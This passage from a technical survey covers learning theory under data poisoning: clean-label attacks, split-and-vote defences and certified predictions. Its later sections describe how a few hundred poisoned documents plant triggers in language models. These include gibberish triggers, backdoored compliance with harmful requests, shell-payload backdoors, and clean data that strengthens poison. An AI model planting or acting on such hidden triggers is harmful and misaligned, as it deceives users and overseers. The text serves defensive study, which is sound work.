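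Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues extended this to all classes in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025). Their learner chooses a concept at random, and the probability of choosing a concept falls exponentially with the number of mistakes it makes on the sample. The learner's error exceeds that of the best concept by at most order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and they proved that no learner can do much better. For d = 1 and η = 0.001, √(dη) is about 3.2%, compared with 0.1% for ηd. For d = 100 and the same η, √(dη) is about 32%.

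### Attacks that use only correct labels

Checking labels does not prevent targeted attacks, because the adversary can mount a clean-label attack, which adds only correctly labelled examples. If the adversary does not know the test input, these additions do little harm to ERM. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary that knows the test input and may add as many examples as it likes. The paper measures the attackable rate, which is the probability that the adversary could make the learner misclassify a random test input.

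Suppose a learner must choose an interval between 0 and 1, labeling inputs inside it positive and inputs outside it negative, when every input is in fact negative. One version of ERM outputs the longest interval that contains no negative example. With 1,000 examples drawn uniformly at random, that interval covers about 0.7% of the inputs, which is also the learner's error. To make this learner accept a particular input, the adversary adds correctly labeled negative examples everywhere except in the gap around that input, until that gap is the longest. The adversary can do this for any input that is not in the sample. A learner that outputs the shortest interval containing the positive examples is immune, because correctly labeled examples can only move its answer closer to the truth.

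The same reasoning protects the learner that outputs the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. About 3,500 examples are enough for an attackable rate of 5% with a failure probability of 1%. But finite VC dimension is not always enough, and halfspaces in two or more dimensions are not learnable in this sense. The proof for three dimensions places all the inputs on a sphere:

- The boundary of the target halfspace cuts the sphere in a circle. All genuine data lie on this circle and are positive.
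- Given a test input on the circle, the adversary draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at that input. It adds as many examples from the second circle, all of them truly negative.
- The sample now contains a positive circle and a negative circle that meet at the test input. The learner cannot tell which circle is genuine, and the correct label of the test input depends on that, so it is wrong half the time.

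A margin between the data and the boundary makes halfspaces learnable again, but the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

If the adversary can add at most t examples, Blum and colleagues split the data into 10t + 1 blocks, train a classifier on each, and take a vote. This needs on the order of dt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes every learner needs at least that many. With t = 250, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, dt/ε is 250,000, so the adversary controls about 0.1% of the data. This matches the ηd rule for arbitrary corruption, so in the worst case, restricting the adversary to correctly labeled examples barely helps the learner.

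Other attacks replace examples instead of adding them. Blum and colleagues describe p-tampering, in which the adversary can replace each example with probability p, as under malicious noise, but must give the replacement a correct label. If the adversary can choose which examples to replace, replacing about √m of m examples, up to logarithmic factors, can raise the chance of failure on a particular input from a small value to nearly 1. Hanneke and colleagues point out that such results do not establish what share of inputs is vulnerable.

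Abstaining is another defence. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes a learner that receives examples one at a time and answers only when every concept that fits the past examples gives the same label. An adversary that adds correctly labelled examples can therefore never make it answer wrongly. The adversary can add inputs on which the learner abstains, but only abstentions on genuine inputs count against the learner.

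### Certifying a single prediction

A user cannot tell from a targeted-error bound which predictions to trust. The split-and-vote learner helps somewhat, because the size of the majority shows how many changed training examples a prediction would survive. If 6,000 blocks vote "spam" and 1,000 vote "legitimate", the adversary would have to change at least 2,500 blocks to alter the result, so the prediction is safe against 2,499 changed examples. The prediction can still be wrong, since a filter that labels everything legitimate is perfectly stable but misses all spam.

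*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that outputs a certificate with each label. The certificate is a level η, and the label is guaranteed to be correct if the target is in the class and the adversary changed at most a fraction η of the sample. The learner runs ERM twice for each test input, forcing a positive label on that input in one run and a negative label in the other.

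Suppose the input is a score of 40 and the sample has a million examples. The best pass mark at or below 40 contradicts 300 examples, while the best one above 40 contradicts 5,000. If the true answer were "fail", the adversary would have had to change at least 5,000 examples. The learner therefore answers "pass" and certifies that this is correct as long as the adversary changed at most 4,999 examples.

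The learner can certify an input against every attack at rate η exactly when all concepts that differ from the target on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample agree on that input. No learner with the same guarantee can certify more inputs, because if one of these concepts disagrees with the target on an input, the adversary can relabel half of the examples on which the two differ, and the corrupted sample is then equally consistent with both.

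The share of inputs the learner can certify depends on the distribution D. For halfspaces in nine dimensions with inputs spread evenly over a ball, Balcan and colleagues calculate that the learner can certify more than 80% of inputs when 1% of the data is poisoned. In 100 dimensions with 0.1% poisoned, their formula gives about 93%. For halfspaces with log-concave inputs, they also provide a polynomial-time version that handles malicious noise.

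*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) describes this approach as a generalisation of Rivest and Sloan's 1988 model for noise-free data. The certificates still require the target to belong to a known and fairly restricted class. If the class can fit any labels, both ERM runs make the same number of mistakes and the learner cannot certify anything.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

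Large language models are close to that situation, and their training data come largely from web pages that strangers can edit. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents are needed to plant a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training data per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document consisted of an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

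With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The attack was also about equally effective when the two smaller models were trained on half or double the standard amount of clean data.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

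PAC theory partly explains why the number of poisoned documents need not grow with the amount of clean text. To mislead a learner about an input, the adversary's examples of it must outnumber the genuine ones, and clean text contains almost no examples of the trigger, however much of it there is. A single poisoned document would be enough to mislead a learner that simply memorised labels. The theory does not predict that the number needed would fall between 100 and 250, or that the model would respond to the trigger in prompts it has never seen.

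The ηd rule seems to explain only part of what Souly and colleagues found. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters, so if the data grow in proportion, ηd stays roughly constant for a fixed number of poisoned documents. But the rule would also predict a weaker attack when the same model trains on more clean data, which is not what they found. It also concerns test inputs drawn from D, and D almost never produces the trigger.

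A vote would in principle protect against 250 corrupted documents, but the recipe of Blum and colleagues requires 2,501 separate models. If these shared the 260 billion tokens of the largest run, each would get about 104 million, enough for a model of about 5 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether a trigger survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. The trigger makes a model output an attacker's payload in shell tasks. With the more effective of two kinds of poison, the attack succeeded in 12.5% of attempts on a 4-billion-parameter model after all later training, and in 1.3% on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The results varied between training runs, from 1.9% to 22.4% for the larger model. With the other kind of poison, the average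 success rate never exceeded 0.3%. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the payload.

### Clean data that strengthen the poison

Training a model on a suspicious batch alone can fail to reveal an attack, because the attack may work only when clean data is added. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

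Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps had no effect, and even 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean data led to German answers at most 4% of the time. In a training set of 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were poisoned. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trigger.

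The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, where the trigger was a white patch and the poisoned examples were digits mislabelled as 7. The patch made the classifier label other digits as 7 in 9.8% of cases with 500 poisoned digits, and in 60.5% of cases after 9,000 clean digits were added.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name Michael, so the German trait could belong to either. Training favours the task, which is a much larger part of the input, and ordinary questions from Michael do not involve number sequences. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their regression model, the strength of the backdoor is

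L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which the authors chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The model does not explain why 50,000 or more poisoned lists were enough on their own for another language model, Gemma-3-4b-it.

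This is consistent with the PAC guarantees. Lowering η never raises the error that a learner can guarantee, because an adversary allowed to corrupt more examples can always corrupt fewer. But the guarantee concerns the worst attack at each rate, and one fixed set of poisoned examples may do more harm as clean data are added. Similarly, genuine negatives made the interval learner accept a negative input.

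The experiments of Souly and colleagues are also consistent with this, because their models always trained on clean data along with the poison, which already provided the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models and did not test pretraining, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

A defender who wants to test a batch should therefore mix it with clean examples of the same kind first. Removing whatever distinguishes the batch from the rest of the data may also help. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, though the names were easy to remove because they knew the trigger.
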